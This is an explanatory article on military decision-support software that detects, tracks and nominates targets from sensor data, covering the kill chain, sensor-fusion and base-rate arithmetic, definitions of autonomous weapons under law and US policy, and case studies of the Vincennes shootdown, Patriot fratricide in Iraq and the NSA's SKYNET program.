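# Military AI that predicts and selects targets from sensor data

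## What these systems do and the terms needed to discuss them

Armed forces collect far more images, radar returns and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, so they use software to sort them. Newer versions also estimate what an object is, where it will go next and what a commander might do about it. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s. Early versions relied on intricate decision trees that engineers built by hand. Current ones increasingly use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from many examples.

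An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, but decision-support systems drew comparable attention only after reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine.

### What "trained on global sensor data" can mean

Public sources describe many models, each with a limited job, connected by data platforms. No public source shows that a single model trained on all the world's sensor data exists. The phrase "trained on global sensor data" can refer to a large training archive, a platform with worldwide feeds, or such a single model.

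There are well-documented cases of engineers training a model on a large archive of images or signal recordings, often from many countries, to perform one task on that kind of input. The US company Clearview AI has built a facial recognition system on an archive that it claims holds 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Despite the size of the archive, the system only matches faces. Wood and colleagues, who report these figures, add that its reliability remains unclear.

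Some platforms combine many kinds of data, though much of what is publicly known about them comes from their makers. MetaConstellation, made by the US software company Palantir, brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking transponders and social media posts. Vision models detect and track objects in images, and language models search text for names, places and intentions. Users can set rules that trigger an alert, or type a question in plain English. Wood and colleagues take this description from Palantir's website and warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. Palantir also built the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine data and manage targets. Such platforms query their data feeds and need not train any models on them.

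There is no public evidence of a single model that takes in every data feed and returns targets directly, though military secrecy means outsiders cannot rule it out. In a chain of separate models, by contrast, a mistake by one component enters the next as if it were a fact, so when something goes wrong, an investigator has to find the component that failed.

### One truck through the targeting cycle

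The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, choosing, striking and assessing a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), which sets out American doctrine, names the first five steps find, fix, track, target and engage. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial military reference, lists "assess" as the sixth. In an invented case that illustrates each step, a green six-wheeled truck stands at the edge of a wood, two kilometres from a village. Its tarpaulin may cover rocket tubes or timber.

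In the *find* step, a satellite sends a radar image of a district. A detection model draws a box around every vehicle-sized object and attaches a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.83". The score measures how well the object fits the patterns in the training data, not the probability that the truck belongs to the enemy. An analyst looks at the box and decides whether to send a drone.

*Fix.* The drone's camera now supplies close-up video, and a receiver picks up a military radio transmission nearby. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. In this case it produces a position with a margin of error and a weighted guess at identity, with 0.7 for a rocket launcher and 0.3 for a cargo lorry. Fusion can fail even when every sensor works. If the transmission came from another vehicle 300 metres away, the software has wrongly combined accurate reports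 about two different vehicles. The analyst decides whether the evidence is good enough to call the truck a launcher.

*Track.* The truck drives off. Software links its positions in successive video frames into a track, and a forecasting model predicts it will reach a known firing position in twenty minutes. The truck then passes under a bridge, and two green trucks come out on the far side. Someone has to judge which one was being tracked, and whether to keep the drone on this road when other units also want it.

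*Target.* The system now combines the track with information about available weapons, an estimate of how many people are nearby, and the target database, the official record of sites and their military or civilian status. It produces a nomination, which is a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target. The nomination may include a suggested weapon and an estimate of civilian deaths. A commander, often with a legal adviser, can approve it, refuse it, wait, or have troops stop the truck at a roadblock.

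During engagement, guidance software turns live video and data from the weapon's own seeker into steering corrections. The operator releases the weapon and can still divert some types after release, for example if a car pulls up alongside the targeted truck.

In the *assess* stage, a model compares images from before and after the strike and estimates the damage. People decide whether to strike again and whether to investigate reports of civilian casualties. If they log a timber lorry as a destroyed launcher, the error stays in the records, and engineers may later train a model on it.

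*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, developing target lists and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In real operations, these phases overlap and feed back into one another. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that some targeting decisions are made well before any deployment, when designers settle on general target types. In the case of the truck, somebody had decided, perhaps years earlier, which vehicles the training data would label as launchers.

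### Detecting, identifying, forecasting, recommending

The software performed four tasks on the truck, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Blanchard and Bruun divide the functions of decision support into describing, forecasting and recommending, and note that a system may do only one of these. Describing involves two tasks, detecting an object and estimating its identity.

Detection is the easiest to test because a vehicle either was or was not at a given spot, and evaluators can compare the model's boxes with human-labelled images. Identity is harder to test because a launcher and a lorry may share a chassis, and a vehicle's shape does not show who is driving it or why. A mistake in identification can produce a false positive, which is a person or object wrongly flagged as a target.

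A forecast cannot be verified when it is used. If the commander destroys the truck on its way to the firing position, nobody will learn whether it would have fired. A recommendation depends on what the commander wants to achieve and which risks are acceptable, so two competent officers with the same facts may reasonably disagree about it. A vendor's accuracy figure for detecting vehicles is therefore not evidence of the quality of the strikes its software recommends.

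### Where decision support shades into an autonomous weapon

The clearest difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is who decides whether to attack a particular target. A person gives an autonomous weapon a general instruction, such as "destroy rocket launchers in this valley before dark", and the machine applies it to individual trucks. With decision support, a person decides whether to attack each truck. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads straight to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas one by decision-support software does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

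The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons do not require AI, and the ICRC counts mines among them. Its definition excludes decision-support systems and weapons that are autonomous only in navigation.

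Governments are working with similar language. A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons by consensus. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a provisional draft from December of that year, covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This includes weapons for which a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

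US policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon by who selects its targets. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, limits such a weapon to engaging individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group means particular targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. The weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank those selected and time the shot. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

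The directive's careful wording still leaves gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then seek out and attack them one by one based on the original selection.

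The truck is a harder case if the operator presses "confirm" within seconds of the nomination appearing on a screen, without opening the video. A person has formally selected the target, but the software found the truck, identified it and put it at the top of the list, and the operator added no judgment by confirming. Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk that the human becomes a "passive approver", and connect it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

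Existing weapons show that the differences between the categories may be small. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator launches the attack on a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system launches it. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, according to Just Security. To classify either weapon, one would have to know the settings, the orders, and what the operator does in the seconds available, because inspecting the hardware would not be enough.

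### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the same distinctions by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, such as firing at the truck, before the weapon takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine starts actions without approval, and they continue unless the person monitoring it stops them. A human is out of the loop when, after activation, nobody approves the attack and nobody can stop it, for example because the weapon has lost its radio link.

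Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Because the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous, a military can promise to keep a human "on the loop" and still field an autonomous weapon.

Terms such as "in the loop" usually describe the moment of firing and leave out the earlier steps. An operator who approves a strike on a truck may be in the loop even though software has already dismissed four thousand other vehicles that no person looked at. The terms also don't specify how much time or information the operator had. Many states and campaigners therefore call for meaningful human control, under which people understand, direct and can limit each use of force.

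### Pressure short of killing

The roadblock was an example of coercive action, which is pressure short of killing, such as detention, interdiction, blockade or a deterrent show of force. Forces can use the same software for coercive action. The Lightning Press reference applies the six steps equally to lethal and nonlethal effects, and under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, a target can be a person or group whose attitudes or behaviour forces try to change by non-lethal means. The United States entered a reservation to that definition because its own is narrower.

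Coercive uses, such as choosing whom to detain, fall largely outside the debate on autonomous weapons. Those weapons are defined as systems that ultimately apply force to a target, so a program that ranks people for detention does not qualify, however automatic it is. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision support also raises questions under other bodies of law, including international human rights law.

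### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks that involve AI as it does to any other attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI names three of the law's rules: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. If the truck carries timber for a sawmill, it is not a lawful target, however closely its outline resembles a launcher's. Ordinary vehicles are difficult for software to classify because they become military objectives through how people use them, whereas a warship is military by its nature. The ICRC argues that the cues for such use depend too much on context for a generalised target profile.

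*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose the truck is indeed a launcher, but it is empty and broken down beside a crowded clinic. Destroying it would gain little and might kill dozens of patients, so the commander must not strike. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Some armed forces use a preset figure, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, to guide the judgement. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research centre HCSS, warns that the speed and scale of AI-based decision support could worsen the risks of reducing this judgement to numbers.

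*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. The commander might wait ten minutes until the truck has left the village, choose a smaller warhead, or send the drone back for a second look at the tarpaulin. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC accepted that well-designed and properly used decision-support software may reduce civilian harm, but insisted that the people who use a system, not the system itself, have the duty to comply with the law.

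A commander's duty to assess strikes takes a different form for each kind of system. When a system nominates a truck as a target, the commander reviews that one truck at one time and place, and risks relying too heavily on what the screen shows. If the commander instead releases an autonomous weapon over a valley until dusk, then on the ICRC's reading they must assess in advance every strike it could make in that area and period, including strikes on trucks that have not yet arrived.

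## 1967 to 2003: Combining sensor reports and the first errors of automated weapons

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies to the war in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads through Laos. American bombing had not seriously interrupted the traffic, so Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, wanted an alternative. Correll's *Igloo White* traces the idea McNamara took up to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who was his part-time consultant. According to Nalty's *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official Air Force history, the first plan was for a manned barrier along the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams, with electronic sensors and computers to detect movement beyond it. The plan grew into a much larger effort over the trail itself, where aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors.

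### Listening for trucks in Laos

Laos was neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops there to stop the trucks. In late 1967 the Air Force began operating a secret sensor system, codenamed Igloo White. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* divides it into three parts: the sensors, the aircraft that relayed their signals, and the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.

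Most of the sensors responded to sound or to vibrations in the ground. When a truck passed, the sensor sent a radio signal to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed it to a centre in Thailand. Computers there sifted the data, and analysts assigned air strikes against selected targets. The centre also used the data to predict the times and routes of future convoys, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*. The Vietnam War Commemoration records elsewhere that the centre had two IBM 360-65 mainframes and that one analyst compared the flow of data to an arcade.

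A row of sensors can be used to predict when a truck will reach a given point. In a simplified example, three sensors one kilometre apart detect an engine at 02:00, 02:03 and 02:06. The truck is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, so it should reach a river crossing five kilometres past the last sensor at 02:21, and an aircraft can be waiting there. If the driver stops under the trees on the way, the forecast is wrong, and the operators in Thailand won't know until the next sensor fails to detect the truck.

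Sensors could detect a passing truck but not the damage a bomb had done to it. Crews mostly attacked at night and judged their success by fires and explosions. Reconnaissance aircraft found few wrecks in daylight, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" had devoured them. The Air Force's claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks that American embassy officials believed North Vietnam owned. Drivers may have towed some wrecks away, and mechanics could repair trucks that had looked destroyed from the air, but the claimed totals were still an unreliable measure of lost transport. A planner who subtracted those totals from the enemy's fleet would have underestimated the supplies still getting through.

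### Combining two position estimates

In sensor fusion, a plain average of two reports can be less accurate than the better sensor alone. Suppose an acoustic sensor places a truck 300 metres past a bridge, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 100 metres. A seismic sensor places it 400 metres past, with a standard error of 50 metres. The average is 350 metres, with a standard error of about 56 metres, compared with 50 for the seismic sensor alone.

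A better method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard error squared. The variances are 10,000 and 2,500, so the inverses are 0.0001 and 0.0004. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0005, gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The combined position is (0.2 × 300) + (0.8 × 400) = 380 metres past the bridge. Its variance is 1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000, so its standard error is about 45 metres. If neither sensor has a systematic bias and their errors are independent, no other weighted average has a smaller standard error.

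The software's standard error of 45 metres is calculated as if the two errors were independent. Averaging cannot cancel a surveying mistake that shifts both positions in the same direction. In the extreme case, where the two errors always rise and fall together, the true standard error is (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 50) = 60 metres.

A Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, repeats the calculation as the target moves. It first predicts the target's new position by moving the last estimate forward at the target's estimated speed, and adds some uncertainty because the driver may have braked. It then averages that prediction with the next sensor report, using the same inverse-variance weights. If the truck is expected to cover 330 metres in a minute and uncertainty about its speed adds 3,600 to the variance, the prediction is 710 metres past the bridge, with a variance of 5,600 and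 a standard error of about 75 metres. A new seismic report puts the truck at 750 metres, with a standard error of 50 metres. The report gets a weight of 0.69, and the new estimate is 738 metres, with a standard error of 42 metres.

When no new reports arrive, the filter keeps predicting, but its uncertainty grows. It also assumes that each report is about the truck being tracked. Other software or an operator has to match reports to trucks, and a wrong match can make the estimate less accurate than an imprecise sensor would.

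### Counting the same report twice

Reports about identity need a different calculation, which starts with the base rate, meaning the share of true targets among everything examined. Suppose 100 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, a base rate of 10%. A sensor flags 90% of the hostile aircraft and 10% of the friendly ones. A hostile aircraft is therefore nine times as likely as a friendly one to be flagged, a figure called the likelihood ratio. The sensor flags 90 hostile aircraft and 90 friendly ones, so a flagged aircraft has a 50% chance of being hostile.

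A second sensor, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, examines those 180 aircraft. It flags 81 of the hostile ones and 9 of the friendly ones, so the probability that an aircraft flagged by both sensors is hostile rises to 90%. The calculation is quicker in odds because each report multiplies them by 9, from 1 to 9 at the start to 1 to 1 after the first report and 9 to 1 after the second.

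But suppose the second report only copies the first, because an operator heard "hostile" in his headset and typed it into another console. All 180 aircraft carry two flags, and half of them are still friendly. The probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile remains 50%, but a program that assumes the reports are independent will display 90%. A commander who relied on that figure and fired at all 180 would expect to hit 18 friendly aircraft but would hit 90.

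Most real reports are neither fully independent nor exact copies, so their combined weight lies somewhere between these results. Someone has to trace each report to its origin to judge that weight. A stale database entry was a problem in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran. Such an entry can appear in several documents and look like confirmation.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The roughly 290 people on board all died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks with other data on shared displays and launches missiles at the targets the crew selects.

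Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He could compare the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers. Much of the disagreement concerned identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code.

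| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude at the decision to fire | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and increasing |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide civil air corridor, just over 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual line and manoeuvring to attack |

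Fogarty concluded that the false code had probably been matched to the wrong aircraft, an error that fusion cannot repair. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his IFF unit accepted replies stayed over the airfield until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the unit may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attached the code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

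Many people in the ship's darkened control room heard that announcement, and some thought it came from the signals intelligence team, whose operator denied making it. A petty officer then began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console must have shown it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer passed this to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own display. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached this conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, they added no evidence to the petty officer's mistaken report.

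Navy medical specialists suggested stress had led the crew into "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously bend new information to fit what they already expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of her guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment onto the floor. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Fogarty thought its pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the warnings were too vague for pilots to know which aircraft the ship was addressing.

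One officer stood up and told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate Sides, some 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, though it was not heading for his ship.

Accounts in the official record differ on how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an attacker could also have been climbing or sending a civilian code. The sequence of events partly supports both Crist and Crowe. Rogers had obtained permission to fire at 20 miles before he received any false altitude report, but he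 held his fire at that distance and turned the key only after hearing of the reported descent.

The crew's version also became the first public account. Crowe initially said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large shared screens, which could not display it in real time, and making the IFF search zone follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted crews to practise with simulated airliners flying close to hostile targets, and he wanted the Navy to study how stress affects people in such control rooms. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the captain fires. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran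 Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one faced disciplinary action. The American military conducted the inquiry and decided not to punish anyone, and Iran had not supplied the flight recorder.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an error that began in the software led American Patriot batteries to shoot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles.

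The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot crew's radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They queried its IFF and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer's criteria for such a missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria by starting its descent to land. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

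The missing IFF reply removed the last safeguard. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted set of codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information from other units. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

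On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same error and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident", according to a press account of the official findings in the AI Incident Database. Two radars had seen the aircraft, so the second report was not merely a copy of the first. But two batteries that apply similar criteria to the same flight path are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement should carry far less weight than the textbook calculation gives a second report.

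The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in the whole war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. Friendly fire made up such a large share despite the low error rate because enemy missiles were so rare compared with coalition flights.

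Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design but thought it poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also let operators' skills in tracking other air traffic deteriorate. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

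The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, called for every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's transponder failed. The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had failed in many training exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over a battery's major actions. More control helps only if operators notice when the software is wrong, which people found difficult in later experiments on automation bias.

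## 2001 to 2016: Selecting people for strikes and detention from patterns in data

Aegis and Patriot sorted aircraft by measurable features such as speed, altitude and transponder codes. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States began hunting members of al-Qaeda, who wore no uniform and lived among civilians, often in places where the United States had few troops or informants. No sensor can measure membership of an armed group, so American agencies looked for behaviour that seemed to be associated with it. Drones could watch a house for hours, and phone networks recorded where millions of people went and whom they called.

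### Strikes on people without names

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour resembles that of militants. Suppose drone video shows six men loading rifles into a pickup near the Afghan border, and one of their phones has been in contact with a known militant. They may be fighters, or a landowner's guards who have to deal with the local militants. The drone's crew cannot question them and may never learn who they were.

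Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* refers to records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that American drone strikes in Pakistan killed 2,438 to 3,942 people between June 2004 and February 2015, including 416 to 959 civilians. The ranges are wide partly because identifying the dead afterwards is so hard.

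Phone metadata supplied some of the evidence for strikes. It records which phones were connected in a call, when, for how long and through which cell towers, but not what was said. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in May 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", a remark quoted in The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015). Metadata can show that a phone was at a meeting, but it does not prove who was carrying it or why they went.

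How much software contributed to any particular strike is much less clear. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article, claims a missile that killed members of one family was "almost certainly" fired on a program's recommendation. The article bases this claim on how few informants the United States had in Yemen and how heavily it relied on intercepted signals there.

### What pattern-of-life analysis looks for

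Pattern-of-life analysis reconstructs a person's routine and searches it for habits that analysts associate with a particular role. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two presentations about a program called SKYNET, which applied this method to phone records from Pakistan. The NSA obtained the records in bulk from the country's major telecom companies.

One of the presentations, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), shows that analysts wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterwards. The program also looked for frequent changes of handset or SIM card, phones that only received calls or were often switched off, overnight trips, visits to airports, and pairs of people who travelled together.

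Each of these habits has innocent explanations. A cloth trader may visit Lahore every second week, and a family may share a handset or swap SIM cards to get cheaper calls. The analysts looked for several habits together because the combination is rarer than any one of them. But in a country with tens of millions of phones, a rare combination can still fit thousands of people.

### The SKYNET experiment

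The other presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had about 55 million phone identifiers, or "selectors", that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They described each phone's use with 80 features, such as its average number of incoming calls per day and how often it changed location. They had only seven known couriers' phones to learn from.

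Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. At a setting that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones. The analysts then tried a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, such as whether it visited more than a certain number of towers, and the forest combines the trees' results into a score.

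The analysts trained the forest on six of the seven couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh, repeating this until they had left out each courier once. They also tested it on 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. When the forest missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 180 of these phones, or 0.18%.

The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000. However, the analysts had chosen the new examples partly by travel, which was also the kind of behaviour the forest was learning to recognise. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14.

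### What seven couriers can prove

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model. He also said that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was "completely bullshit", according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The second criticism does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts tested the model on each courier after training it on the others. It may apply to the 100,000 ordinary phones, because it is unclear from the presentation whether the analysts trained and tested the model on the same ones. If they did, the true false-alarm rate was probably higher.

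Ball's point about numbers holds either way. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The seven may also have worked for the same network and copied one another's habits, in which case data on six of them would help find the seventh but be of little use for finding couriers elsewhere. The security specialist Bruce Schneier had already drawn attention to a US National Research Council report and to the lack of training data for such programs in *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work*.

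The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, whereas a random 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. The forest therefore did better than chance at finding phones the agency already suspected. But those suspicions don't prove that the 21 phones belonged to couriers, and the other 479 remained unexplained. The Intercept noted that some of the names visible on the list belonged to members of Pakistan's intelligence service.

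The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The presentation labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. He already had a number on an American terrorism watch list, so the label probably did not come from SKYNET. A journalist who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders and carries their tapes home may well move like a courier. His high score was therefore a reasonable result for a search for similar behaviour, but it was not evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

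### Why most people flagged can be innocent

As with Patriot, the base rate matters as much as the error rate. Suppose an agency searches a population of 1,000,000 for the 1,000 members of an armed group, using a classifier that finds 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 members and 9,990 other people, so only about 8% of the people flagged would be members. Its overall accuracy would be about 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a program that flagged nobody.

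Analysts can raise the score at which the program flags a person. This removes many false positives but also misses more members. They can instead keep the original threshold and require confirmation from a second source. The table gives invented but plausible figures for both approaches. Its last row assumes that the second source confirms 90% of members and 1% of non-members, and that its errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

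| Method | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% | 400 |
| Finds 30%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 300 | 100 | 75% | 700 |
| First setting plus independent confirmation | 810 | 100 | 89% | 190 |

Independent confirmation works best here, but if an investigator needs a day to check each of the 10,890 people flagged, the task will occupy about 44 investigators for a year. It would take less work to have an analyst reread the phone records that triggered each flag. But innocent people who travel like couriers will still look like couriers in those records, so the analyst might wrongly confirm half of the innocent people flagged. The list would then contain 810 members and 4,995 others, so only 14% of the people on it would be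 members.

The result also depends on the size of the population searched. SKYNET's better figures were a 50% miss rate and a 0.008% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a search of the invented population would flag 500 members and 80 others, so 86% of flags would be correct. Nobody outside the agency knows how many of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. If 1,000 did, the same rates would produce 500 correct flags and 4,400 false ones, so about 10% would be correct. If 100 did, about 1% would be correct. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.18%, the program would have wrongly flagged 99,000 phones.

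Whether such rates are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) observes that 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, where a mistake means someone misses an email. Air passengers flagged by mistake usually face extra scrutiny or a missed flight, and *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year in the European Union from passenger screening that is 99.9% accurate. The same arithmetic applies to the type of system Wood and colleagues discuss, which ranks people for possible lethal action. Israel's Lavender is one example.

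### From a match to a strike

The two SKYNET presentations do not support a report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that software rather than human intelligence was deciding the location of the next drone strike. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. Their workflow had a "human in the loop" who evaluated the travel reports and set priorities, but this person reviewed intelligence and did not approve attacks. A courier may also be more useful alive, since the CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one.

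Just Security considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone. It was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders consulted. But a match could still have influenced a strike by drawing a drone to someone's house or by making ambiguous video look more suspicious. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the program. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker who believed the United States was trying to kill him, sued the government, but a judge dismissed the case after the government invoked state secrets, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The public record therefore does not show whether a SKYNET match led to anyone's death.

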